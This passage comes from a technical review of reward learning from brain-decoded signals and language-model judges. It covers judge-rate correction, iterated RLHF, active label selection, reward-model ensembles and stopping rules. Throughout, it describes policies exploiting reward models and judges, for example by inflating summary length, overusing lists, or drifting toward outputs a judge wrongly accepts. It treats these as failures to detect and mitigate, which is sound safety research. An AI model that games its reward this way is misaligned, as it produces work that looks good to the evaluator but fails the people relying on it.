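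The final policy needs its own check. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have an automatic judge rate many outputs, then apply the earlier correction for noisy rewards to its approval rate. If the judge accepts a share $m=0.3$ of bad outputs and rejects a share $f=0.1$ of good ones, an approval rate of 60% means that about $(0.6-0.3)/(1-0.3-0.1)$, or 50%, of the outputs are good. Both $m$ and $f$ are estimated from human labels, so the number of labels limits the precision. By their variance formula, 100 labeled outputs of each kind leave a margin of error of about ±9 points, even if the judge rates unlimited outputs. Having people judge 200 of the policy's outputs directly would give ±7 points. For a decoder with both error rates at 38%, the correction leaves a margin of ±28 points.

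The correction is therefore worthwhile mainly when the judge is accurate or when a designer can reuse the human labels for several policies. Reusing the labels after training is risky because a policy trained against a judge tends to move toward the bad outputs that the judge accepts, which changes the judge's error rates. The estimate remains valid if the share of good outputs changes, but not if the error rates do. For a weak decoder, asking people about the final policy is simpler and more precise.

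No study of brain-decoded rewards appears to have checked all three stages against explicit judgments. In language models, Mahmoud and colleagues came close to such a check by separating the judge's mistakes from the rubric's omissions, although they used a panel of models as the reference.

### Labels for the policy's current behavior

If the audit shows that the reward model fails mainly on new kinds of behavior, the designer can collect labels on the current policy's outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with a small language model. In each round, the latest policy answered instructions, a larger gold model labeled pairs of answers, and a new reward model learned from the labels.

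In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence, even when each reward model learned only from the newest labels, so more data alone does not explain the improvement. Keeping the labels from every round worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

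The most reliable method restarted the policy from its original version each round. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the latest policy, which had already exploited a reward model. That policy did not recover even though fresh labels had improved the reward model, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The gold model produced their labels, so the labels were correct by definition. In a stack, fresh labels would still contain the decoder's consistent errors. Those errors may be unusually common on new behavior, because the policy moved toward actions that earned too much reward. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can stabilize shared blind spots. Each round therefore also needs some new explicit judgments, and possibly a recalibrated decoder.

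Some brain-signal experiments have used labels from current behavior on a small scale. In Batzianoulis and colleagues' study, people watched each new path that the robot arm produced from the learned map. Xu and colleagues instead collected every label before training, so the labels didn't cover later behavior. This gap probably did little harm, because they phased out the decoded reward.

Repeated rounds would be slow with a weak decoder. If each round needed the equivalent of 1,000 perfect labels, a decoder that is right 65% of the time would have to supply about 11,000 labels. At one action every 1.5 seconds, each round would take more than four and a half hours of watching.

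### Choosing which actions to ask about

Active selection reduces the amount of labeling needed by asking for labels only where they are likely to be useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested it on decoded brain signals in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*. A simulated robot arm had to carry a block around an obstacle to a goal, which took at least 33 to 41 moves. As in the navigation study by Akinola and colleagues, the decoded labels trained only a guidance network, not the reward.

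For each possible move, the network estimated the amount of evidence that the move was good, $e_g$, and that it was bad, $e_b$. Its confidence was

$$c=\frac{e_g+e_b}{e_g+e_b+2}.$$

Confidence is 0 with no evidence and 0.5 when the evidence totals 2. When confidence was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the accuracy of the feedback, the robot slowed down so that the person could watch the move. Otherwise it continued at full speed without a label. The formula measures only the amount of evidence, so confidence is also high for a move with strong evidence on both sides.

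The main tests used simulated feedback with random errors. The guidance network received 1,000 labels when the feedback was 60% accurate and 300 when it was 70% accurate. With the same number of labels but no active selection, it performed 55% worse at 60% accuracy and 43% worse at 70%, on a measure that combined success with path length. The comparison system requested a label for every move, so it used many labels on the familiar stretch before the obstacle. Requesting labels for random moves would also have spread them over more attempts, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Some of the gain may therefore come from skipping moves at all, rather than from choosing which ones to skip.

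They also kept a second store of labels that matched the network's own confident predictions. These labels were 80% accurate when the feedback was 60% accurate, and 88% accurate when it was 70%. This works for random errors, because the network learns the majority pattern and filters out exceptions. If a decoder consistently labeled one kind of bad move as good, the network would learn that pattern, and the wrong labels would pass the filter.

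Six people then used the complete system while wearing EEG caps, and it sped up learning for four of them. The decoders for the other two were right only about 51% of the time, and no method of choosing questions can fix that. The experiment did not test people without active selection, so the 55% and 43% figures come only from simulation.

Results elsewhere are mixed for active selection, which means choosing which comparisons to label. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found no significant improvement when an ensemble was used to choose which summaries people should compare. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains over existing methods on real and synthetic preferences. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection worked well in most control tasks when synthetic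 labels came from one consistent source, but no method beat random selection when the labels came from a crowd.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection when language models were trained on their own newly written answers. Each round of active selection also took about 20 times as long. It did seem to protect one small model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in general ability. The paper's explanation for the lack of a consistent advantage is that a language model's fresh answers are already varied and informative. A robot's attempts are less so when it repeats the same approach to an obstacle, so active selection may be more useful in robotics.

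Actively chosen labels should not also be used as the audit set. They overrepresent cases that are difficult for the model, so the model's agreement with them would not show how often it is right overall.

### Several reward models instead of one

Another way to limit exploitation is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on identical data with different random seeds. They tried combining the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose four models give an output a score of 2 and the fifth overrates it at 7. The overrating raises the mean to 3, but the lowest score is still 2. The variance is 4, so with a penalty weight of 0.5 the third method lowers the reward to 1.

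Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. Best-of-n sampling still led to overoptimization when they used the mean, but not when they used either of the two cautious methods. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty, of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably limited the policy's improvement.

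*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion. Ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. On a summarization task, a policy could still exploit features that every member scored highly, and its summaries doubled in length. On a task that rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. An evaluator trained on the same preference data detected less of the decline in quality than one trained without those data.

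A short calculation shows why this is a serious problem for a stack. If every member learns from the same decoder's labels, member $j$ has an error $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is the decoder's consistent error and $u_j$ is the member's own. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that for $J$ members with independent errors of their own,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{average disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

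In the earlier example, half of any gain in score was real. Five reward models would lower the total error variance from 1 to 0.6 and raise the real share to 63%. Infinitely many would raise it only to two-thirds, the same limit as with unlimited labels. The decoder's error $c$ does not appear in the formula for disagreement, so the five models would disagree just as much whether the decoder were perfect or ten times worse. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the models' scores alone can reveal such a shared error. Detecting one requires outside evidence, such as explicit human judgments.

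More varied training labels could help. A designer could train each member on a different person's decoder, or train some members on explicit ratings. Decoders that all learned from the same programmed errors would still share the limits of the rule that generated those errors.

In experiments with real language-model judges, the gains were small. A panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent judges. On mathematics questions, a panel of five chose correct answers about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did. No method of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain mean, but the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the questions per attempt, so the test could not detect small differences between methods.

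Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ*. Newer methods, such as Hahami and colleagues' penalty, can use a single model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes outputs whose internal features lie far from those of the starting policy's outputs. This penalty can catch unfamiliar outputs on which all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, but it would miss a decoder's consistent errors on familiar actions.

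Researchers have tested these ensembles and penalties on language models, but apparently not on rewards decoded from brain signals. The robot-arm experiment used its confidence measure to determine when to request a label, not to lower the reward.

### Deciding when to stop

A KL penalty, a cap on training steps or a lower weight on the learned reward can each restrict optimization. Someone still has to choose how much to restrict it, and neither the proxy reward nor disagreement within an ensemble is a reliable guide.

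*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that stops training after two consecutive declines in a separate evaluation score and keeps the best earlier version of the policy. In simulated training runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs. A rule that stopped training when the training loss leveled off missed 62% of the overoptimized runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones.

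These figures depend on how Zhang and colleagues built the simulation. Apart from noise, scores in the healthy runs rose steadily, while those in the other runs peaked and then fell. Real policies often level off. Once quality is constant and scores differ only by random noise, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order.

The evaluation score must also measure something that the reward does not. Oh and colleagues used one weak reward model as the judge and trained policies that beat the starting model in more than 90% of the judge's comparisons. In some runs, however, the policies' accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points.

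The natural outside measure for a stacked reward is explicit human judgment of the current policy, without the decoder. If people rate two versions of the policy separately, they would have to judge about 700 actions from each to detect a drop from 70% to 65% approval at two standard errors. Direct comparisons can need fewer judgments. If people prefer the older version's behavior in 60 of 100 independent pairs, the result is two standard errors from an even split. The designer should then test the chosen version on new judgments, because the best of several noisy scores is probably too high.

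Brain-signal researchers have tried only simpler limits, such as phasing out the decoded reward on a fixed schedule or using decoded labels only to guide exploration. Kim, Shin and Jang used the simulated arm's success rate to choose the weight on their decoded reward. This was a sensible measure because it does not depend on the decoder's output, but their results were too noisy to identify the best weight.
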